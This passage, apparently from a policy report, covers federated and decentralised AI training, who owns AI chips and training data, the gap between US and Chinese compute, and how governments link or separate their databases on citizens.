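The new shared value is 0.09 + 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.57. The aggregator does the same for every other parameter, and the hospitals start the next round from these new values. Without hospital A the value would have been 0.53, so a small hospital's refusal to take part changes little unless its patients are unusual.

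The patients' notes and test results stay in the hospitals. Each hospital sends the aggregator its model's parameters and its number of records, which the aggregator needs to weight that hospital's contribution. But Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) note in *From Pilots to Production* that researchers have shown attackers can recover some training data from these parameters without seeing the records.

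Secure aggregation hides each hospital's contribution from the aggregator. Suppose A and B privately agree on the number 4. A adds it to its weighted value of 0.09, and B subtracts it from its 0.18. The aggregator receives 4.09, −3.82 and 0.30, which still add up to 0.57, but it can't work out A's or B's original value. The finished model can still leak information about patients, so the hospitals may also add random noise to their parameters, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

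The method doesn't determine who gets the finished model. Sherpa.ai says all participants typically receive a copy. But a developer acting as aggregator could write a contract that lets it keep the model and charge the hospitals to use it.

### How close it comes to pooling the data

Sherpa.ai, which sells a platform for federated learning, tested how much accuracy the method loses. It adapted existing language models to answer medical exam questions and to judge whether financial news is positive or negative. It divided each public dataset among five simulated institutions, which trained alone, trained together by federated averaging, or pooled their data. The table shows results for the model that did best on the medical tests and for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on the financial ones.

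| Test | Each institution alone | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical board exams (MedQA) | 65.9% | 71.4% | 74.0% |
| Medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) | 59.3% | 74.2% | 76.3% |
| Financial news (FPB) | 69.1% | 86.3% | 87.2% |
| Financial headlines and posts (FiQA-SA) | 65.0% | 90.2% | 91.5% |

In these four cases, federated training achieved between 68 and 95 percent of the improvement that pooling the data would have brought. But with another medical model, it achieved only about a third of the improvement from pooling on the entrance exams.

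The scores for institutions training alone may be misleadingly low. To make the institutions differ on the medical tests, Sherpa.ai gave each one a different mix of correct answer letters, so one might have many questions with the answer A and another many with the answer C. A model trained at one institution could learn to choose the most common letter in that institution's data. Real hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and ways of writing notes, which is a different and probably harder problem.

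*Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding items such as drugs and test results in clinical notes, and on identifying how those items were related. The models were graded by F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed items and false alarms. With two sites, federated training scored 85.0 for finding items in one site's notes, compared with 85.6 for training on pooled notes. For identifying relations in the same notes, federated training scored 86.0, compared with 64.8 for sites training alone.

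The sites trained and sent only a small add-on to the model. It had 42 million parameters, about half a percent of the model's 8 billion. A site could do its share of the training on one consumer graphics card, so even a hospital with little money for computing could take part.

To test larger groups, Li and colleagues randomly split notes from three sources into as many as ten parts and treated each part as a separate site. They used a smaller model with 1 billion parameters. With up to five sites, federated training was nearly as accurate as training on the pooled notes. With ten, it scored 3.9 points lower than pooling on items and 7.5 points lower on relations. Accuracy fell much further when sites trained alone.

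Ten real hospitals could do worse than the simulated sites, because notes from different hospitals differ more than random parts of the same notes do. They could also do better, because each simulated site had less data as the number of sites grew.

Li and colleagues also tested their models on notes from the Yale New Haven Health System, which hadn't taken part in the training. The best federated model scored 73.0 there, compared with 39.7 for the same language model without the extra training. The test used only 291 sentences from four patients' records. If the result holds up, a developer could sell a federated model to hospitals that contributed nothing, so the contributors have a good reason to negotiate over who owns it.

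These experiments all start with a model that someone else has pretrained on an enormous amount of text. Pretraining from scratch on scattered data has gone much worse. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training*, Großer, Heuer and colleagues (2026) gave 800 simulated holders about 1,000 short passages each. A model trained on the pooled passages reached a perplexity of 89, meaning it was roughly as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing among 89 equally likely ones. The federated models reached perplexities between 216 and 384.

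Großer and colleagues used tiny models with 16 million parameters, and a few large holders would probably do better than 800 small ones. The gap disappeared when they fine-tuned the models and compared them on ordinary language tests. But even models with no pretraining scored about as well, so good results after fine-tuning are weak evidence of how well federated pretraining worked.

For now, institutions that pool their knowledge this way mostly improve models such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. They can specialise a model using data they hold separately, but they still depend on a large developer to build it.

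### The right to withdraw

In federated averaging, a hospital can leave at any time, but its data will still have influenced the model. Suppose hospital A leaves after ten rounds. Hospitals B and C have repeatedly trained from averages that included A's values, so the aggregator can't remove A's influence by subtracting A's last update. It would have to retrain the model from the start without A. Otherwise, the aggregator keeps a model trained partly on A's records, even though A still holds them all.

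Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, designed a language model that keeps the contributions apart. They first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text. In their design, each data owner then

1. takes the public model and makes a second copy of one large block of parameters in each layer, which becomes the owner's "expert";
2. trains the expert on its own data while everything in the public model stays fixed;
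3. hands over the expert, along with a set of numbers that indicates which kinds of text it suits.

The combined model uses those numbers to choose up to four experts for each token at each layer. The experts are compatible because each was trained alongside the same public model. Nobody needs to see all the data, and the owners can train their experts at different times.

Shi and colleagues trained seven experts on collections that stood in for private data, including news, computer code, mathematics and Reddit posts. They report an average relative improvement of 41 percent over the public model, but the average scores in their results rise by less. With seven experts, the average score rose from 42.4 to 52.4, a gain of 24 percent, and in a smaller version with three experts it rose from 36.9 to 47.8, a gain of 30 percent. Much of the gain came from mathematics and programming, which the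 public model could barely do. Without those two subjects, the gain with seven experts is about 12 percent.

Pooling data still works better when compute isn't limited. In the smaller version, a model trained on all the data together scored 51.5, compared with FlexOlmo's 47.8, but used twice as much compute. With the same compute as FlexOlmo and half the data, the pooled model scored 46.3.

A data owner can withdraw by having its expert removed from the model, which takes no retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but performed about the same on unrelated tasks.

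A data owner has more power if it can withdraw the expert trained on its data than if it only stores the data locally. A publisher that lets a developer train on an archive kept on its own servers can bargain only once, before the training. If it can withdraw its expert, it can license the expert for a year and then ask for more money, and the developer loses the use of the expert if it refuses. The publisher can also withdraw the expert if the developer starts selling the model to a government the publisher distrusts.

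An owner can demand more if the model would lose more without its data. FlexOlmo's public model scored 76.0 on writing news and the full model scored 80.7, so the owner of the news collection has little leverage. In mathematics the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, which gives the owner of the mathematics data more. As in the earlier training experiments, an owner also has more leverage if the developer can't get the same knowledge elsewhere.

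Withdrawal also works only on copies the owner can control. Shi and colleagues published FlexOlmo's parameters online, so anyone who has downloaded them can keep using every expert. A developer could also distil the complete model into another one just before a licence expires. A publisher would therefore need a contract that forbids this and some way to check how the developer uses the model.

Handing over an expert can reveal some of the data too. Shi and colleagues gave models the opening words of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether the models reproduced what followed. A model trained on the mathematics collection reproduced 1.6 percent of the documents almost exactly, FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7 percent, and the public model, which had not been trained on them, reproduced 0.1 percent. A publisher might accept that risk, but a hospital probably shouldn't unless it adds noise during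 training.

### Three nuclear weapons laboratories

Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore are the US Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories. Each holds data that it can't easily share with the other two. Commercial language models often give bad answers to questions about the laboratories' work because little of that data is on the internet. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes how the laboratories built a shared prototype called Chandler. Executives at all three agreed to a memorandum that let the laboratories exchange model parameters but not the underlying data.

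The project began with unclassified research papers, all recent, which the laboratories divided among themselves and used to continue training Meta's Llama 3 models. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) reports that federated training of the 8-billion-parameter model took 28 hours, while training it at one site on all the papers took 45. The federated version was faster because the three laboratories worked at the same time.

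Sandia's first set of real laboratory data held only about 150 million tokens, which is tiny for pretraining. In September 2026, Kotevska and colleagues reported that the laboratories had since installed the system on classified machines, including El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The laboratories have used it to train models on proprietary data held across all three sites. When Carlson presented the project, a federated run with a 70-billion-parameter model was still in progress, and the team was adapting the system to train models of physical processes.

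Kotevska and colleagues also describe an experiment on four of the department's other supercomputers, with more than 1,700 chips from three manufacturers. Each site trained on a different kind of chemistry problem. After eight rounds, the shared model made better predictions than any site's own model. This shows that sites with different specialities can train one model together. The data was public, so the experiment didn't test whether private data would stay private.

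The published accounts cover speed and reliability in much more detail than how good the laboratories' models are. Kotevska and colleagues warn that nobody has validated methods for measuring how much data leaks from shared parameters in systems this large. They report that federations most often fail because people and institutions don't coordinate, and that contracts and legal approval often take longer than the technical work.

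Still, the project shows that a state can train one model on separate stores of data without merging them. This could help a state extend its lead over other states, because it can use sensitive data that it could not previously use together. An official in the nuclear weapons programme told Sandia Lab News that the government will need to keep retraining models on classified data. The separation between the laboratories did little to constrain the government, because all three answer to the same department. Hospitals owned by different companies, or ministries in different countries, could more easily refuse to take part.

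Governments could use the same approach on their own populations. Sherpa.ai distinguishes between institutions that hold the same kind of record about different people, as the hospitals do, and institutions that hold different information about the same people. Its example of the second kind is financial institutions that investigate money laundering together, each contributing what it knows about the same customer. Sherpa.ai didn't test the approach on the second kind. But if it works well there, a tax office, a health service and a police force could jointly calculate a risk score for each citizen without sharing their files.

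To read one person's complete file, an official would still need to link or merge the government's databases. A law that only forbids merging would prevent that but might allow the joint risk score, which could be enough to decide whom to search or deny a visa. To limit that power, the law would also have to restrict what agencies may train or calculate together.

### Contact tracing in 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, governments wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near someone infected. Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all smartphones, built a joint system for these apps in spring 2020. The system followed the same principle of bringing the computation to the data, though no one trained a model with it.

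Each phone broadcast a random code over Bluetooth, changed the code every 10 to 20 minutes, and stored the codes it received from nearby phones. People who tested positive could choose to upload the keys that had generated their recent codes. Every other phone downloaded those keys and checked for matches itself. The health authority could set how close and how long a contact had to be to count as risky, but it never received a list of who had met whom.

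Some governments wanted that list. Britain's first app sent the contacts of people with symptoms to a central database, which would have helped epidemiologists study how the virus spread. But Apple restricted how apps could use Bluetooth in the background unless they used the joint system. In a trial on the Isle of Wight, the British app detected about 75 percent of nearby Android phones and only 4 percent of iPhones. The government abandoned the app in June 2020 and adopted the Apple and Google system. Germany had already given up its plans for a central database. France asked Apple to lift the restriction, but Apple refused, and France went ahead with a central app.

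Apple and Google also set the terms of use. Only public health authorities could offer an app, normally one per country, and the app could not collect location data. In April 2021 the companies blocked an update to the app for England and Wales because it would have asked infected users to upload a list of places they had visited.

The system therefore limited what governments could learn about their citizens more reliably than a promise would have. Singapore's app also stored contact records on people's phones, but the government held the key to decrypt them. It had assured people that the records were only for contact tracing, then disclosed in January 2021 that the police could obtain them for criminal investigations. People elsewhere were protected because the system gave the authorities no way to read their contact records, not because the records were stored on their phones.

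Apple and Google had the power to make that choice. Elected governments in London and Paris had asked for something else, and voters had no direct way to overrule the two companies. The companies' rules protected privacy in this case, but the same control over phones would have let them impose rules that served their own business. Keeping data on people's devices reduced the power of governments and made them more dependent on the companies that wrote the software.

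### Dispersed data and dispersed computers

Training across many computers can look like federated learning even when nobody has dispersed the data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed training" for a run that one organisation coordinates across several sites, and "decentralised training" for one with many independent contributors and no central coordinator. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a far larger run split among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

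Decentralised projects try to build large models without a single company in charge, by combining computers that many people own. The main obstacle is slow connections, because in ordinary training the machines exchange their changes after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years.

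Projects get around this by letting each machine work alone for many steps between exchanges and by compressing what it shares. Researchers have gone up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. But the loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and Epoch AI estimates that a run with 10,000 participants might need six times as much compute to get the same result.

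The table compares three of these projects. The operation counts for the two 2026 runs are estimates based on the size of each model and the amount of text it was trained on.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 data-centre chips |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | At least eight data-centre chips per participant |
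| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer chips |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training run as the largest of its kind. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, but that meant eight Nvidia B200 chips, which few private individuals own. The model scored 67.1 on the MMLU test of academic knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 of Llama 2, a model of similar size that Meta released in 2023.

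Pluralis-8B is smaller but more widely dispersed. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided the model into seven stages and gave each contributor only one, so that none would hold the whole model. Although machines joined and left throughout the 40-day run, training was 63 percent as efficient as in a data centre. Pluralis, the company behind the project, kept some central control. Its software selected which machines could join and assigned each one to a stage, and its servers saved copies of the model during training.

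At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the leading models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, so they would catch up in roughly five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies will gather enough chips to catch up this decade. Kryś and colleagues also expect the hyperscalers to stay ahead, because they own far more chips and can adopt any training method a decentralised project invents.

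These projects could still weaken a leading developer somewhat by giving more people a usable model that no single company can withdraw. But they don't give data holders any new power, because they have mostly used public web text. Covenant-72B's organisers assigned portions of that text to the participants, and a program checked whether each participant's update improved the model's predictions on the assigned portion more than on other text. This check catches participants who copy someone else's work or skip the training.

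The check works only because the program also has the text. A hospital could not undergo the check without revealing its patients' notes, so an open network would have to trust that the hospital had trained on real records. The nuclear weapons laboratories could combine private data with dispersed computers because they already knew and trusted each other. A network that anyone can join would need another way to detect false contributions.

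## Measurements of inputs: who holds the chips, the data and the money

Projects that train models over the internet remain far behind the leading developers mainly because their members own too few chips. Estimates of who owns the world's AI chips and what developers pay for data help show whether chips or data are harder for a rival to get.

### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI reports that Google had the most, mainly because of TPUs, the chips it designs for itself.

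The companies that own the chips often aren't the ones training models on them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. No single developer controls the supply, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend on a few cloud companies, including Google, which competes with both of them.

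Computing power is just as unevenly divided between countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an estimate of about 70 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China.

No public register lists who owns these chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates ownership from chipmakers' revenue. It works out how many chips each chipmaker sold, then divides them among the buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Nvidia, for example, has said only that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, so Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates of how much each customer bought. Every chip is then converted into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak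 speed with that of Nvidia's H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3.

The results are rough. Another Epoch AI summary puts the same five companies' share at about two thirds of the total, not 71 percent. The count omits smuggled chips, so it probably understates China's share. Peak speed does not account for memory or software, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns against relying on it alone.

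The figures also go out of date quickly, because world capacity doubles about every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that pace held through 2026, about 70 percent of the capacity in place at the end of the year was added after the 71 percent estimate.

### Measuring a Chinese data centre from space

Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity in four steps:

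1. They measured the cooling units visible in satellite images. The amount of heat these can remove limits how much power the chips inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for powerful AI chips, about 286 megawatts in all.
2. They looked for signs of activity, such as moving fans and water vapour, and concluded that three of the four were running.
3. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips would have been available when each building opened. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
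4. They converted these to H100-equivalents. One 910C counts as about 0.76, while Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5.

The estimate for Horinger was 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Cottier and Bye's 90 percent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, without allowing for uncertainty about Colossus 2 itself. Satellite images can't show how many racks are full, so the estimate also depends on a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The site should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

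Two sites are a poor guide to national totals, and at least two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger. Production figures give a broader view. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing capacity than Nvidia. But Nvidia sells to many countries, and Chinese companies have bought its chips, so the gap between the United States and China is smaller than that between the two companies.

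American export policy could quickly change how much computing power China has. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

### What developers pay for data

Nobody has made a comparable estimate of who owns the world's training data, partly because many companies can hold copies of the same text. Payments for data are the next best measure. The table compares some of the largest known payments with spending on infrastructure. The licence fees and OpenAI's data budget come from press reports, because the companies seldom publish their terms.

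| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Amazon to the *New York Times* (2025) | $20–25 million a year |
| OpenAI to News Corp (2024) | About $250 million over five years |
| Google to Reddit (2024) | About $60 million a year |
| OpenAI's budget for human experts and training tasks (2025) | About $1 billion |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors and publishers (2025) | $1.5 billion, once |
| Capital spending planned by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft (2026) | $650 billion |

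The last figure, from Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, covers four whole companies. Their data centres also run search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, so the figure overstates what AI developers spend on compute. Even so, compute costs far more than the licences. The three licences in the table together cost about $135 million a year. The Horinger site, which is small by American standards, cost an estimated $6.4 billion, enough to pay for all three for more than 45 years.

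In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million works. The settlement was the largest publicly reported copyright recovery in American history at the time, and it equals about 20 hours of planned spending by the four companies in the table.

The settlement didn't give authors much control over future training either. It covered past copying and gave Anthropic no new licence, but the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. By then Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. If other courts agree with the judge, an author who refuses to license a book can't stop a developer from buying a copy and training on it.

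Developers pay much more for data that people make to order. Surge AI, which hires people to write and grade training examples, reportedly had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024. Other companies build training tasks, each with a program that checks whether the model succeeded. In one such task, a model must complete a purchase in a copy of an online shop. In 2025 Anthropic's leaders reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on such tasks within a year.

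This pattern fits Acemoglu and colleagues' theory reasonably well. Publishers whose facts appear on many other sites are paid little, while people who can supply something new, such as a specialist's worked solution to a hard problem, are paid more. This isn't a clean test of the theory, because a licence may also cover protection from lawsuits or the right to show articles to users.

### Who can afford it

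Most scattered data is for sale at prices that a leading developer can easily afford but a newcomer may not be able to. At $3,000 a book, half a million books would use up the entire budget of almost any start-up. If courts or legislators made payment compulsory, the cost would resemble the fixed costs of privacy law, which burden small firms most. Authors would receive more money, but fewer companies might be able to train a competitive model.

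A rich developer can also buy the supplier. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, one of the largest companies that organise people to label and write training data. Google and OpenAI, both customers, reportedly moved their work to other suppliers because they didn't want Meta to learn what they were training their models to do. Since they could switch, the purchase probably did little to hold them back. It would have mattered more if Scale had been the only company with the right experts.

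Chips are harder to replace in this way because, unlike data, they are rival goods: OpenAI can't install a chip that Google has installed. Extra money doesn't immediately produce more chips either, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Chip production became a binding constraint on AI computing in 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

Even a wealthy AI developer can't buy all the data it might want. A hospital may be legally unable to sell its records, and a company may refuse to license its data to a developer that could displace it.

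### Data from a developer's own users

Every conversation with a chatbot creates data that the developer receives first and often alone. A user who rejects an answer, explains the mistake and accepts the second attempt shows the developer where its model fails and what a better answer looks like. Laws that disperse existing archives don't affect this supply of new data, and a localisation law changes only where the developer stores it.

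Most developers train on consumers' conversations unless the user objects. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University read the privacy policies of six leading American developers in 2025 and found that all six appeared to do so by default. The terms differed in their details at the end of that year:

| Developer | Conversations with consumers | Business customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Used for training unless the user turns this off | Not used by default |
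| Anthropic | Used if the user allows it, with the switch set to "on" when the company first asked | Not used by default |
| Google | May be used unless the user turns off saved activity | Not used for training without permission |

Anthropic adopted its terms in the autumn of 2025. Before then, it did not train on consumers' chats by default. It keeps conversations for up to five years if users agree to training, and for about 30 days if they refuse. A company can change such terms whenever it wants more data, and few users read the new version.

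Businesses get better terms for their data than consumers do because they have more bargaining power. A bank with 50,000 employees can take its contract elsewhere if a developer insists on training on its documents, while a consumer who objects can only change a setting. A data cooperative might win consumers the same terms as the bank.

The value of this data is uncertain because the search experiments measured the value of clicks, not conversations. Developers' willingness to make unpopular changes to their privacy terms suggests they expect the data to be useful.

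Reducing this advantage would require limiting what data developers collect, making them share it, or helping users move to rivals. Each option has drawbacks. For example, sharing conversations would expose more private information than sharing search queries, because people discuss their illnesses, marriages and employers with chatbots at length.

### China: plenty of data, fewer chips

China has about 1.4 billion people, and its companies and government collect vast amounts of data about them. By Harari's reasoning, this should make China very hard to beat. China also has far less compute than the United States, so comparing the two countries gives a rough test of whether data or compute matters more.

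| Source | What it measured | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall ability, 2023 to early 2026 | 7 months behind on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Caixin Global | Gap between the best models in Stanford's 2026 AI Index | 2.7% behind |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months behind |
| Axios | Kimi K3 on front-end coding, July 2026 | Ahead of the American models named |
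| EconoTimes | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 11–12 points behind the top closed models on one index |

The first estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score combining many tests. The second is from Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The third is an evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

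These results conflict less than they seem to, because a gap of 2.7 percent can still take months to close, and a model can be excellent at one task and mediocre at another. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, "all but erased" the American lead. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the same model significantly below the frontier in cybersecurity. Its successor reached the level of one proprietary American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The lag in overall ability is probably several months.

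China's lag fits the view that compute limits developers more than data does. China has a huge supply of data on its own population, but this hasn't put it ahead. Brookings reports that a shortage of compute, caused by export controls and limited capital, is holding Chinese developers back. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

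The size of the lag, however, suggests that compute isn't decisive either. Suppose a country's models depended only on its total compute, and capacity in both countries doubled every seven months. With 15 percent of world capacity to the United States' 70 percent, China would be almost 16 months behind. The average lag was less than half that. Chinese developers may have saved compute through better methods, published research, or distillation from American models.

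Chinese companies can also use chips that don't appear in China's share by renting computing abroad. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. Running a finished model for customers doesn't directly help its developer train the next one, but it can bring in revenue and users.

Comparing China with the United States can't settle the question alone, because the two countries differ in too many ways. Chinese developers have less capital, work under censorship, and have limited access to some foreign markets. Much of China's data, such as payment records and camera footage, is of little use for training a general-purpose model. The data is also divided among technology companies that compete with each other and guard what they have. The comparison would be more informative alongside the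 opposite case, a small country with a huge number of chips and little data of its own.

### Cheap training runs and open models

Compute would be a weak source of power if developers could match the leaders with very little of it, and some have come close. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5 and Grok 4 because their developers haven't disclosed the details.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (operations) | Capabilities score |
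|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as Grok 4 with roughly an 86th of the compute, and close to GPT-5 with about an 11th. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. The margins of error for the four newer models overlap, so their order means little, but the differences in compute are too large to be explained by errors in the scores.

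But these models arrived several months after the ones they matched. A follower knows which methods worked, so it can skip many of the failed experiments, and it may also learn from the leader's outputs. Training compute normally includes only what was used to produce the released model, not the research that preceded it. The leader can also apply any efficient method to many more chips. Efficient training therefore helps developers stay within a few months of the leader more than it helps them overtake it.

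Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are also open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. This is probably the strongest evidence against the idea that a few owners of chips will control AI. A hospital or a small country can run a capable model without permission from its developer, and the developer can't withdraw it.

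The models' openness has little to do with decentralised data. Their developers gathered data and compute in one place, then chose to give the models away. They can choose not to release the next one, and anyone who wants to run a large model still needs chips, which increasingly include Chinese ones. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to be used for training, which could weaken American control over compute.

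### Specialised firms with private data

If private data gave a lasting advantage, specialised firms should be able to beat general models in their own fields. Bloomberg tried this in 2023 with BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that drew about half of its training text, some 363 billion tokens, from financial archives the company had collected over decades. Later that year, researchers found that GPT-4 did better on several of the same tasks without access to the full archive. This suggests that OpenAI's greater compute mattered more than Bloomberg's collection for reading and classifying financial text. Bloomberg still has a profitable business selling the data, because a general model cannot supply this morning's bond prices without a source.

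Cursor, whose software suggests the next change as a programmer types, had more success. It handled more than 400 million requests for suggestions a day in 2025. The company retrained its suggestion model several times a day using records of which suggestions programmers accepted. One new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28 percent more often. Cursor reported these figures itself, and they compare two of its own models, not its model with a rival's. But a frontier developer couldn't have bought Cursor's records of accepted suggestions from publishers or produced them with extra compute.

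Cursor had this advantage because it pooled data from many programmers. A law that kept each programmer's records separate would have protected the larger developers from that advantage.

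## Case records: governments that merged or separated their databases

A government needs facts about particular people to control its population, and neither extra compute nor synthetic text can supply them. Governments already hold many of these facts, but in separate places. The tax office has records of people's incomes, the health service has records of their illnesses, and the police have records of their arrests. How much this separation limits a government depends on how easily its officials can join the records, and on what stops them.

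### How separate records become one file

Officials can easily join two databases that use the same identity number. Otherwise, they can use record linkage, which compares details such as names and birth dates to judge whether two records describe the same person. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard theory in 1969.

Suppose the police know that a suspect is listed in a city register of one million people. Each entry initially has a one-in-a-million chance of being his. Each detail that agrees then multiplies an entry's odds by the chance that two records of the same person would agree on it, divided by the chance that records of two different people would.

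| Detail that agrees | Chance if same person | Chance if different people | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the entry is his |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 95% | 1 in 25,000 | 23,750 | 2% |
| Surname | 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 96% |
| District | 80% | 1 in 50 | 40 | 99.9% |

These invented figures assume that the details are independent. Three fairly ordinary facts are enough to pick one person out of a million. But a government that linked records for 10 million people with this much certainty would still link about 10,000 of them incorrectly.

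Linking records used to require data in neat fields, but much of what governments know is in case notes, scanned letters and video. A language model can extract the names, addresses and relatives from a social worker's notes, and facial recognition can identify a stranger on camera. Suppose an agency has a million case notes of 750 words each. A clerk who spent five minutes on each would take about 42 years to read them, working full-time. A model that costs $1 per million tokens could read them all for about $1,000.

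AI can also link records that share no names or dates. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used language models to match pseudonymous online accounts to the people behind them, based on what those people had written. When tuned so that nine in ten of its matches were correct, their method found up to 68 percent of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none.

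### The National Data Center and the Privacy Act

In the 1960s, 20 American statistical agencies held more than 600 major datasets on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Economists asked the government to bring these datasets together (Kraus, 2013, *Statistical Déjà Vu*). A committee led by Richard Ruggles of Yale recommended a national data center in 1965, because researchers often couldn't find out what data existed, let alone use it. A presidential task force agreed the next year, expecting the center to save money and spare people from answering the same questions twice.

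The planners wanted only statistics, but to study how income relates to schooling, for example, a researcher has to link each person's income record to their school record. At hearings in 1966, the center's supporters couldn't explain how it would differ from a system for compiling dossiers. Congressman Cornelius Gallagher accepted that they meant well, but he worried about what "an innocent statistical center could turn into" as officials added tax, health, school and police records over the years.

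The Bureau of the Budget, which was developing the plan, then offered to store only samples and summaries. Edgar Dunn, a consultant who had written one of the proposals, admitted that his neglect of privacy was "a gigantic oversight". In 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the center, and by 1970 the government had stopped working on it.

The dispute also drew attention to the records agencies already had. A Senate survey found more than three billion records on individuals, and Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974. The Act generally forbids an agency to disclose a person's records without consent, with exceptions that include "routine uses" the agency announces in advance. The Senate committee behind the bill argued that dividing executive power among departments makes the government more accountable, and that national data banks without legal safeguards would undermine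 this. In 1988 Congress added rules for computer matching between agencies, and stated that they didn't authorise a national data bank.

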